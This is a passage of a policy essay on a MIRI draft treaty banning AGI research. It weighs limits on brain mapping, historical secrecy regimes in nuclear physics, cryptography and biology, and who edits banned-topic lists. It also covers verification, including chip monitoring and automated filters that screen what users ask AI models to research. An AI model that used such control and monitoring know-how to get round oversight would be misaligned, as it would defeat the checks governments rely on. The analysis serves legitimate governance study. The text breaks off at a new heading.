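The male fly figures come from IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports more than 300 million connections for the same map. The two figures probably differ because the reports use different ways of counting connections. The mouse sample comes from MICrONS, a project that took more than 150 neuroscientists seven years, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*.

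The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen quickly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts it at $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Today's methods would probably cost more, because mammalian neurons are larger and people have to spend longer correcting the software's mistakes.

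Even with a complete map of a brain's wiring, researchers would be far from having a learning algorithm. Scientists have had the worm's wiring for forty years, and their models still reproduce only particular behaviours. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody can yet reliably infer what a circuit does from its structure, and that no method records every signal from every neuron in any animal's brain. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how circuits behave and learn. Zador and colleagues think a coarse model of the whole mouse brain is feasible within five years, and they aim for a working model of the human brain within twenty. Someone could still discover a useful learning rule sooner, without a complete map, through theory and small experiments.

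### The MIRI draft and the medical cost

The MIRI draft does not restrict brain research now, but its notes keep "the door open" to restricting connectomics and brain-inspired AI if such work seems likely to lead to superintelligence. Connectomics is an odd inclusion because it is a way of measuring brains, not building AI. If one brain-inspired program did well, an agency might use the notes' wording to restrict brain-mapping laboratories too.

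An agency might be tempted to focus on brain emulation laboratories because they are easy to find. They need electron microscopes, large staffs and enormous data stores. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if related specialities are included. The people who might turn a neuroscience discovery into an algorithm are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect that a small project on an alternative to today's AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

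Much of the harm from restricting the laboratories would fall on patients. In September 2026, *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成* (刘, 2026) reported a new map of the mouse's motor cortex, based on 547 experiments that traced where its signals go. The map divides the region into 16 parts and may help explain why amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease that causes paralysis, kills some cells and spares others. Jain and Lichtman (2026) hope that detailed wiring maps will reveal "fingerprints" of neurological and psychiatric diseases. Most of these benefits are still hopes, so delaying connectomics would harm patients less today than delaying clinical trials would, but it could deprive them of treatments later.

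Restricting only research on the brain regions involved in learning would still harm patients. The ventral striatum is central to learning from reward, and Patel described in a talk recordings from it in people with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its activity became less predictable in patients who responded to electrical stimulation, and this change could help doctors judge whether the treatment was working.

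### Controlling only the conversion into AI

A narrower rule would restrict only the step that turns a brain mechanism into a general learning system. All brain experiments and maps would stay unrestricted, including the motor cortex map, the fly maps and the recordings from patients. This rule resembles the one on adapting mathematics to AI, and it works well for most of the research here.

The male fly map shows how quickly people can begin converting a brain map into software. IlSoftware.it reports that within days of the map's publication, the programmer Alex Wormuth had connected a simulation of the network to the video game Doom. Wormuth chose which neurons would control moving, turning and shooting, and used two dopamine neurons to signal damage, to see whether the network could learn to play better. A sensible agency would ignore this project because nothing about it suggests a general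 learning system, but the agency would also have had little chance of stopping it.

Some brain-inspired projects aim for more general learning. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2024) turns a theory of neuromodulators into a program meant to keep learning throughout its life. Under the rule, its developers could test the method on small tasks but would need permission to apply it to general-purpose models. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training general-purpose models directly on human brain data. Hospitals could still record this data, and inspectors could check for it in the training data of any run above 10²² FLOP.

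The rule is hardest to apply to computational neuroscience, where scientists test a theory by turning it into a program. Suppose a researcher has a theory of how neurons in the cortex adjust their connections. She simulates 10,000 neurons and checks whether their activity matches recordings from mice. To do this she has written a learning algorithm, which a colleague could train on text the same day. An agency could decide whether she needs approval by looking at what she compares her results with. She could match animal recordings without approval, but would need it to try to beat other AI systems at language or programming.

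If published experiments showed how the cortex learns in enough detail to build AI from it, a few people could do so in secret, and a restriction imposed then would come too late. An agency would need an earlier warning, which it could get by running its own version of the BabyLM challenge each year, training small models on 100 million words with the best published brain-inspired method and with an ordinary transformer. If the brain-inspired method had a large and growing lead, the agency would have good reason to start reviewing new papers on how the cortex learns. It could still leave brain mapping and clinical work unrestricted.

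## How earlier bans in nuclear physics, cryptography and biology drew their lines

Nuclear officials in the 1940s had to keep bomb designs secret without closing down physics, and the United States took years to find a workable line. An agency that wants to leave brain maps unrestricted but control their conversion into AI faces a similar task. The United States later tried to restrain research in cryptography, the study of codes, which is largely mathematics. In biology, scientists and officials have restricted particular microbes and experiments.

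### Nuclear secrets that are "born classified"

Physicists began censoring themselves before any law required it. In February 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, Leo Szilard of Columbia University urged colleagues to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb. His first attempts failed, but in June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for a committee to review papers on nuclear fission before journals printed them. Authors could publish later under the original date, so they kept credit for being first.

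Physicists' restraint in publishing may have set back the German bomb project. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes an American paper, withheld by agreement, which showed that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists tested graphite too, but got the wrong result and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

After the war, Congress replaced this voluntary system with a law. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, from December 1945, would have restricted "related technical information" and left "basic scientific information" free. Legislators dropped this distinction because they found the boundary too hard to draw. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* instead created a single category, "restricted data", which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons". It also covered all data on producing fissionable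 material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) or using it to generate power.

Restricted data is "born classified": it is secret from the moment someone produces it, before any official has seen it. The rule applies to private citizens as well as government scientists. A physicist working alone could lawfully make a discovery, but she could not share it with anyone who lacked a security clearance. If she lacked one herself, she might lose the right to keep her own notes.

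Restricted data was secret by default, and the new Atomic Energy Commission could release it only after finding that publication would not adversely affect the nation's defence. This test was hard to meet because almost any result might help an adversary a little. In 1954 Congress relaxed it, requiring only that publication pose no "undue risk".

The MIRI draft's research ban is similar to this system in that a training method covered by Article VIII would be illegal to publish as soon as its inventor thought of it.

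### How basic physics became free again

Scientists did much to narrow the 1946 definition, and they had started before Congress wrote it. In late 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, asked his adviser Richard Tolman to propose a policy for releasing its results. According to Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, Tolman's committee of seven scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, saw good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought such control would weaken the country disastrously in perhaps twenty. In August 1946 four senior reviewers told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information".

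At first, reviewers examined documents one at a time. In 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000. The next year the Commission tried a quicker method by issuing a guide to fields unlikely to involve secrets. Once a laboratory had permission to work openly in one of those fields, its director could release papers without sending them to the central office. More than half of the technical papers that the Commission's laboratories published in 1949 were released this way.

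By 1950 the Commission's policy was close to McMahon's original proposal. It kept weapons information secret and left basic science free unless it related directly to weapons. Two years later, rules for outside contractors allowed a project to start in the open if it might produce restricted data but was not intended to. An AI agency could likewise let the student working on attention begin freely, and require a report only if her method's savings turned out to grow with the size of the model.

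The secret area kept shrinking. The Commission began releasing most information about civilian reactors in 1955, and in 1957 the United States and Britain opened all their research on controlled fusion, the attempt to generate power from the reaction that drives a hydrogen bomb. By the end of 1972 only three kinds of programme were still secret to any great extent: nuclear weapons, the separation of certain isotopes, and naval reactors. Officials did eventually separate basic physics from bomb design, but it took them a quarter of a century of guides and individual judgements. In 1947 and 1948 some also misused their power by withholding documents about radiation experiments on people, partly for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity.

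### Control of uranium, and the *Progressive* case

The 1946 Act restricted materials as well as information. It gave the Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. It exempted research facilities that produced material too slowly to yield enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission had to distribute enough material for widespread independent research, but could not give any one applicant enough to build a weapon. A training threshold follows the same principle, since it permits scientific use only up to a set quantity.

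The main court test of the secrecy rules came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government sued, and in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from printing the technical parts. He ruled that the legal definition of restricted data was neither vague nor too broad as applied to this article.

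Warren did not think the article would let a reader make a weapon. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because the work also requires a large, sophisticated industry and talented scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war. Bill Joy made a similar argument for giving up dangerous knowledge.

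The injunction lasted about six months. Physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret, and the Department of Energy classified their letter. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts that seven newspapers printed the letter anyway, and another published a private citizen's account of how the bomb works. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in November 1979. No higher court ruled on whether Congress may make a private person's ideas secret from the moment they are conceived.

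Most people had complied with the Commission's requests. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, because the Commission asked them to. Quist knows of no other case in which the government took an unwilling private party to court over restricted data.

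Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from testing its first atomic bomb in 1949, with help from spies such as Klaus Fuchs. But only five countries had a hydrogen bomb when Warren ruled, more than 25 years after the first American test. The hydrogen bomb stayed rare even after newspapers published its principle, which suggests that the difficulty of getting the materials and building the industry did more to limit its spread than secrecy about the design.

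### Voluntary review in cryptography

Cryptography required no material like uranium that a government could control. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had advanced cryptography largely to itself. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Researchers at MIT soon found a practical method, called RSA, which relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from their product is extremely hard.

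The government's first attempts at control were clumsy. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to an engineering society from his home address, warning that papers at its coming symposium might violate arms export law. The agency's director later denied that it had tried to suppress research. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers to ensure that their universities would provide legal support. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that George Davida of the University of Wisconsin then received a secrecy order for an encryption device he had tried to patent. He faced two years in prison if he described its principles to anyone except federal agents. The order gave no reason, no end date and no route of appeal. The government withdrew it in June 1978 after public protests.

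In 1980 a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer looked for a compromise. It rejected a rule that would have made authors submit every cryptography paper to the NSA. It proposed that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. An author who disliked the agency's suggestions could ask a committee of five to review them, and could then publish regardless of the committee's advice.

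By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under this system and objected to two, and the parties settled both disputes. *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (National Research Council, 1996) reported that the reviews were continuing, that the agency had asked for only a few changes, and that academic research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm.

But the review changed almost nothing, so it barely restricted research. The most important ideas were already public when it started, and the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Earlier secrecy had not stopped others from finding those ideas either. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had worked out both public-key cryptography and a version of RSA by 1973 and kept them secret. Researchers in the United States discovered both independently within about four years.

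Davida was the only member of the study group to vote against its plan. He feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and he doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real systems. *The Polar Express* would have supported his doubt, since it contains both new mathematics and tests on Muon.

Wallerstein thought cryptography was unusually easy to review. It had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also used cryptography every day, so its reviewers understood what they read. AI is a far larger field. A single conference, NeurIPS, accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025. If reviewers objected to the same share of papers as the NSA did in cryptography, that conference alone would produce over 200 disputes.

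### Code as a munition

The export rules had much more force than voluntary review. They placed most strong encryption software on the Munitions List, the government's register of military goods, and required a licence to send it abroad. By the mid-1990s the limit was usually a 40-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer testing a billion keys a second would try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, but would need more than two years for 56-bit keys. The limit therefore let companies export only products that a well-equipped agency could break.

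That definition was precise and anyone could check it, but it failed because it did not limit what foreigners could write or download. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, for free, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. American companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign rivals whose products had no such limit. Banks and online shops also needed strong encryption.

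Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper on Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised, along with its source code. The State Department told him that he needed an export licence. After he sued in 1995, it explained that the export rules covered the code and the instructions but not the paper, as the appeals court recorded in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). An AI agency would draw a similar line if it let mathematicians publish a formula but restricted the training code that uses it.

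A district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. That December, President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Department of Commerce, and officials stopped treating it as a munition. Bernstein would still have needed a licence, and he challenged the new rules too. According to Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds that the Export Administration Regulations*, he won in the district court in 1997 and before a three-judge appeals panel in May 1999, but the courts let the government keep enforcing the rules during its appeal.

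The case left open whether the government can restrict code, although people often cite it as having settled that it cannot. On 30 September 1999, the appeals court withdrew the judges' opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but did not decide how far the government may restrict it. A ban on publishing methods for training AI would probably face the same challenge, and its drafters could not be sure whether it would survive.

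Under the rules of January 2000, companies could sell encryption products to private customers almost anywhere (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revisions to Encryption Items*, 2000). Programmers could put source code online without prior review if they charged no licence fee for products that used it, though they had to tell the bureau where it was (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000). Under a 2002 rule, companies still had to wait 30 days for a review before they exported mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2002). The bureau did not drop publicly available mass-market encryption software from the export rules until 2011.

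### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

The quarrels over cryptography reflected a wider worry that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences study concluded in 1982 that Soviet agencies had obtained a great deal of American technology, but little of it through open scientific communication. In September 1985 President Reagan signed a directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which still shapes American policy.

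The directive leaves the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research at a university or laboratory, the government has to classify it. The agency funding the work should decide whether to classify it before awarding the grant, so that scientists don't finish a project and then learn they can't publish it. The Defense Department reaffirmed the policy in 2008 and 2010, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

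The directive defines fundamental research as basic or applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, regardless of how dangerous they are. A Stanford comparison of training rules for language models would qualify, but the same comparison inside OpenAI would be proprietary and get no protection. This difference hardly matters for a ban on AGI, because both studies could help someone train a larger model.

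The directive's protection is also weaker than it appears. Soon after Reagan signed it, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that a careful reading revealed a loophole. The directive allows restrictions that "applicable U.S. statutes" provide for, so it would not block a law passed by Congress against certain AI research.

### Asilomar and the lists of dangerous experiments

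Biologists set their first limits themselves. In 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that a common gut bacterium might pick up a gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to let most of the work resume.

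At the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, scientists matched precautions to the estimated danger of each kind of experiment. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice. Riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. The scientists advised against a few experiments, including copying genes from the most dangerous microbes. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this advice into rules for the laboratories it funded. It relaxed them over the next several years as experience showed the work to be safer than people had feared.

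Academic biologists generally followed the agreement. They had written it, it delayed most of them only briefly, and NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored the rules. It did not restrain the Soviet government, which started a secret biological weapons programme at about the same time and used genetic engineering to improve its germs.

Later American rules rely on lists. Laboratories must register with the government before they handle any of several dozen "select agents", such as anthrax bacteria or the Ebola virus, and their staff must pass security checks. A few experiments with these agents, such as making one resistant to a drug used to treat it, also need special approval. With a list, researchers know exactly which work is regulated, but the list can cover only the dangers that somebody has thought to include. In 2018 a Canadian team described how it had rebuilt the horsepox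 virus from DNA fragments ordered from a company. Horsepox was not a select agent, yet the same approach could help someone rebuild smallpox, its close relative.

### The policy of 2024 and the order of 2025

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy covering federally funded research on listed pathogens if the work could reasonably be expected to produce one of nine outcomes, such as making the pathogen spread more easily or evade a vaccine. A stricter tier applied to work that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The scientist assessed the work first, the scientist's institution checked the assessment, and the funding agency made the final decision.

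The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. One day earlier, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order defined this as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, and that could have significant consequences for society. It listed seven outcomes but no pathogens. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement policy, so for months scientists had only the order's short definition to work with.

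One of the seven outcomes is resistance to treatment, which ordinary medical research often produces. Scientists who study tuberculosis may grow the bacteria with a new drug until resistant ones appear, so that doctors know which mutations to look for in patients. In July 2025 journalists reported that NIH had suspended dozens of projects under the order, including studies of tuberculosis. A funding pause in 2014 had also stopped scientists from adapting the MERS virus to mice for vaccine tests, but NIH exempted that work a few weeks later.

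The order's phrase "significant consequences" is no more exact than "dramatically" or "materially" in Article VIII. When officials must apply such words under a deadline, they risk more by wrongly approving a project than by wrongly stopping it, so harmless work near the line is the first to be stopped.

### Which steps toward mirror life to forbid

The debate about mirror life is closer to the one about AGI, because the thing people want to prevent does not exist yet. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from a right-handed sugar. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. The immune system might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it.

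In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Some of them had earlier hoped to build mirror cells themselves. The group thought this was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody attempt it and that funders not pay for it.

Few biologists defend making a mirror bacterium, but they disagree about where research leading toward one should stop. Short mirror proteins are promising drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly, and the 38 scientists wanted research on them to continue. The mirror ribosome is a harder case. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could make long mirror proteins far more cheaply than chemists can, but it would also remove one of the greatest obstacles to a mirror cell. Other biologists, who have no interest in mirror life,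 are trying to assemble an ordinary cell from nonliving parts. Someone could use what they learn to build a mirror cell once mirror versions of the parts existed.

These steps correspond fairly well to the stages of an AGI project. The bacterium is like the finished system, the ribosome is like Tern's training method, and the work on ordinary synthetic cells is like the mathematician's theorem. But biologists know roughly which parts a mirror cell would need, while nobody can write a similar list for AGI.

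### Definitions, scarce materials and agreement

A line might hold because its definition is clear, because people need something scarce to cross it, or because researchers agree with it.

| Case | Clear definition | Scarce input | Researchers' agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | not at first | fissionable material | mostly | slowed the spread |
| Review of cryptography papers | no | none | mostly | stopped very little |
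| Export of encryption | yes | none | no | largely gone by 2000 |
| Recombinant DNA | fairly | none | yes | held, then relaxed |
| Select agents | yes | samples, in part | mostly | misses unlisted germs |
| Mirror bacteria | only for the finished cell | specialist skills, for now | strong on the cell itself | too early to judge |

The clearest definition in the table failed within a decade, while "restricted data", which covered nearly a whole science, still protects nuclear secrets. But good definitions did limit the harm to researchers the bans were not aimed at. The Commission's guide to unrestricted fields did this for physicists, but the 2025 order failed to do so for tuberculosis researchers.

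The nuclear case is the best evidence for basing a ban on control of a scarce material, and Scher and colleagues use it as their model for computer chips. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets countries run reactors and uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to help check that nobody diverts the fuel. Their draft would likewise let companies keep their chips, under inspection. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was stricter, since it made the government the owner of all fissionable material.

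A limit on chips gives less protection than a limit on nuclear material, and that protection weakens faster. The computing needed for a given level of skill has fallen by a factor of three every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall at that rate. Each new bomb also needs its own uranium or plutonium, whereas a thief who copies a finished model's weights needs only enough chips to run it.

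As a field of research, AI looks more like cryptography. Its methods are mathematics and code, people abroad can rediscover them, and much of the economy already depends on them. On those grounds alone, a ban on publishing AI methods would probably fare no better than the ban on exporting strong encryption. But encryption ran on any home computer, so the government had nothing left to control once the methods were public. Someone who learns Tern's method still needs thousands of chips to train the largest models with it.

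Agreements among researchers have worked best when the researchers had to give up little. The physicists of 1940 delayed publication during a war they wanted to win, and most of the biologists at Asilomar could soon resume their experiments. Under the MIRI draft, many AI researchers would be asked to give up their speciality, possibly for decades. Biologists also depended on public grants and acted before their work was commercial. Genentech, the first big genetic engineering company, opened in 1976, after Asilomar, and nobody sells mirror bacteria. AI companies earn a great deal from their research and pay for it themselves, so no agency could stop them by withholding a grant.

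Negotiators can also narrow a ban to what inspectors can detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where, as Scher and colleagues note, they were difficult to detect. The signatories kept testing underground for decades. An AI treaty on the same principle would cover large training runs but not small experiments, where much of the progress in algorithms has started.

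## Who may redraw the line, and what makes it widen

A treaty that restricts research by topic needs a list of topics, and somebody has to keep it up to date. Drug laws have the same problem. After Britain banned the stimulant mephedrone in 2010, dealers moved to similar substances the law did not yet cover. In 2011 Parliament let ministers ban a new substance quickly, for up to a year. AI methods change at least as fast as street drugs. A list drawn up in 2016 could not have included the transformer architecture, nor one from 2023 the Muon optimizer.

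Whoever edits the list of banned topics also has to remove those that turn out to be harmless, as American officials did when they relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA. If adding a topic is easier than removing one, the ban will widen over time even if nobody intends it to. Its scope therefore depends on who can change the list and how, as well as on the original wording.

### The powers of the Research Controls division

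In the MIRI draft, the Research Controls division sorts restricted research into controlled and prohibited categories. It interprets these categories and may also modify them, and even the definition of restricted research, when conditions change or when a researcher, an organization or a government asks. Each member country sends a representative to the division, which is part of the treaty's technical body. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, appoints the technical body's Director-General to a four-year term, and either country can veto the body's decisions.

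The Director-General can change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. If the Director-General restricts the graduate student's attention method on 1 March, the student can publish again at the end of the month unless both countries agree to keep the restriction. She may have missed a conference deadline by then. The Director-General will nearly always use this emergency power to widen the ban, because waiting another month to lift a restriction seldom endangers anyone.

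Either China or the United States could veto a decision by the division to add a topic to the restricted list or remove one. Scher and colleagues consider it a strength that members cannot easily weaken the agreement under short-term pressure. But a topic that both countries once agreed to restrict would stay on the list for as long as either wanted it there.

The draft's clause on technical changes also omits Article VIII, which covers research, from the list of articles it applies to, even though Article VIII refers to that process for changing its own categories. This is probably an oversight, but a defence lawyer would use it.

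The obvious objection is that the treaty bans whatever a committee decides to count as AGI research, so a parliament that ratified it would not know what it had agreed to forbid. The committee would also be under pressure from companies that wanted their products left alone and from security officials who feared missing something. Outsiders might not notice if it gave in to either, because the resulting list would look just as official.

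Scher and colleagues reply that AI changes too quickly for a fixed text. For example, if someone found a way to train AI efficiently on consumer hardware, the division might need to restrict that work promptly. The technical body would also test models trained within the legal limits to see whether AI was improving despite the ban, and could use the results to revise the list. They accept that "overzealous actors could, if left unchecked, impose misguided restrictions", and they rely on the Council's slower review to prevent this.

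Their reply is a good argument for having an editor, but not for giving the editor so much freedom. New training methods appear every month, so an agency must be able to add one quickly. Questions such as whether to restrict brain mapping come up much more rarely, and governments could take a year to answer them. A safer treaty would let the division add methods within an existing category but require a formal amendment to create a new category.

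### Safeguards on changing the list

Legislative approval is the strongest check on a committee that wants more power. British ministers' temporary drug bans lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within 40 days. But few legislators could judge whether a training method was dangerous, and they could not debate it in public without describing it. The MIRI draft gives national legislatures no part in changing the list. Even a formal amendment takes effect for every member country once the Council's members agree.

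That arrangement might fail in the United States. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions made by members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, after it took effect were not law that American judges could enforce. Congress would therefore probably have to approve each change to the list or authorize an American agency to adopt it. Congress has delegated a similar power before, in a law that lets the Attorney General ban a new drug temporarily, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in 1991.

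Expiry dates would counter the tendency of lists to grow. A topic might drop off after two years unless the division showed that it still mattered. But legislators can renew out of habit. Congress set some surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire in 2005, then kept extending them until 2020. Expiry is also risky where a single lapse would do lasting harm, because nobody can withdraw a method once it is public. It therefore suits doubtful cases, such as the attention method, better than decentralized training. The MIRI draft has no end date and provides for a review conference every three years.

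The draft does not let individual researchers appeal, although an appeal would protect them. Only a government can start a dispute, and the government accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A researcher can ask the division to clarify or change a rule, but if the division refuses, she has to persuade her own government to take up the case. In 1980, cryptographers had a committee of five to review the NSA's advice. A similar panel could hear AI researchers' appeals while the restriction stayed in force, so an appeal would not release a dangerous method.

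Published rulings would help people who never appeal. The American tax agency publishes many of its answers to individual taxpayers with their names removed. A supervisor could use a similar collection to learn how the division had treated other methods that saved 15 percent. But readers would learn from a ruling against a powerful method that the method worked. The division could publish its reasons, the size of the saving and the type of model, and leave out the method.

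The last safeguard is the rule against vague criminal laws, which courts enforce. An American criminal statute must give fair notice of what it forbids and must not leave police and prosecutors to decide that for themselves. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people stopped by the police to show "credible and reliable" identification, because the law did not explain what would count. A statute that copied "dramatically" and "materially" from Article VIII would be open to the same challenge. Legislators could replace those words with figures and named methods, but such details go out of date fastest, so a law that satisfied the courts would depend even more on whoever updates it.

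### How inspection affects the choice of topics

The editor also has to consider which topics inspectors can check. Scher's 2026 paper on verification lists 28 possible mechanisms. Eight are meant to find or deter secret projects, twelve to monitor organizations that have declared themselves, five to check what declared chips are doing, and three to stop methods and capable models from spreading. Scher's descriptions suggest that some restrictions would be much easier to check than others.

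| Restriction | What inspectors could examine | Likely success |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI chips | design software and chip factories | good, since few companies supply them |
| All new AI training | whether monitored chips are training models or only running them | fairly good on monitored chips |
| New methods in approved training runs | the code for each run | fairly good on monitored chips |
| Better training data | the data, including how much of it AI generated | poor until someone defines "better" |
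| Small experiments with new methods | research plans, papers and testimony | poor outside declared organizations |

The last row is the most serious problem for a ban on topics. Scher calls the amount of computing that many such experiments need "effectively undetectable", so a treaty would have to rely mainly on what people reveal.

That is more practical than it sounds if few people matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers who matter.

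Inspectors who interviewed everyone affected by the ban once a year would see 20 people each working day if it covered only the 5,000, 280 if it covered everyone who attends the conferences, and 40,000 if it covered ten million people with basic skills. A ban on statistics or software engineering would therefore be far harder to check than a ban on improving general-purpose models. But a narrow register, such as a list of company employees, would probably have missed some entrants in the public contest that produced Muon.

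Negotiators can leave out a topic that inspectors can't check, as they left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban treaty. They can also cover it with a broader restriction that is easier to check. Scher notes that if a treaty banned all new AI training, inspectors could aim simply to tell whether chips were training a model or running one. He thinks most realistic definitions would be harder to enforce. But that ban would also stop the radiologist from training her tumour classifier. An agency that kept missing violations of a narrow rule would have a continuing reason to ask for a broader one.

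Scher warns that governments could misuse these mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could harm unrestricted work. He suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve each search warrant. That would protect people from careless searches, but the judge would still apply whatever list the division had written.

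### When AI systems do the research

All of this assumes that people do the research. The MIRI draft's limits rest on a related assumption by Scher and colleagues that, as of August 2025, existing AI models did not "obviously seem capable enough" to substantially advance superintelligence just by running. Inspectors could therefore focus on training and let companies keep serving their existing models.

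By June 2026, Scher expected this to change. He wrote that the leading AI companies were working to automate the labour of their own engineers and researchers. People were still important, but he thought the balance between people and AI would probably shift substantially within several years. He thought that by the time a treaty took effect, AI systems would probably do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it. This is a forecast, but a treaty drafted today could not safely assume it is wrong.

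If models can do research, a ban has to cover what people ask them to do. Suppose one of Tern's engineers asks an existing model to invent a cheaper training method, test it on small networks and report the best version. She has not trained a large model, and the one she is using is legal. To stop her, the law would have to forbid the request or require the company that runs the model to refuse it.

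Scher suggests automated filters that read users' requests, the model's answers and its use of other software. AI companies already filter for some forbidden uses, such as help with weapons. He expects that adding AI research to those uses would be fairly easy, but that proving to foreign inspectors that the filters covered everything would be hard. He also thinks close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring researchers. That is true when a model works alone, but when a person is asking the questions, the filter monitors her too.

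A filter would also have to apply the treaty's vague words automatically, millions of times a day. A question about orthogonalizing a matrix might come from an aircraft engineer or from someone improving Muon. If a service answered a billion requests a day and its filter wrongly stopped one harmless request in 10,000, it would stop about 100,000 of them every day. Most of the users affected would never learn which rule they had seemed to break.

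Governments could instead limit which models anyone may run or build. They could publish a list of approved models or, in an example Scher offers, cap computer code at 5 percent of a new model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research. Because AI research is largely programming, either rule might also deprive hospitals, banks and scientists of good programming help. As Scher acknowledges, nobody can yet establish the limits of a model's abilities, so a low score would not prove that a model was safe.

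Automating research also makes counting researchers less useful. A secret project now needs both skilled people and chips, and interviews may reveal the people. Scher points out that a project with sufficiently capable models would need only chips. He therefore wants governments to prevent such models from being built or spreading. This moves the focus of the ban back from research to the AI systems that could do the research.

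### The AI Nanny

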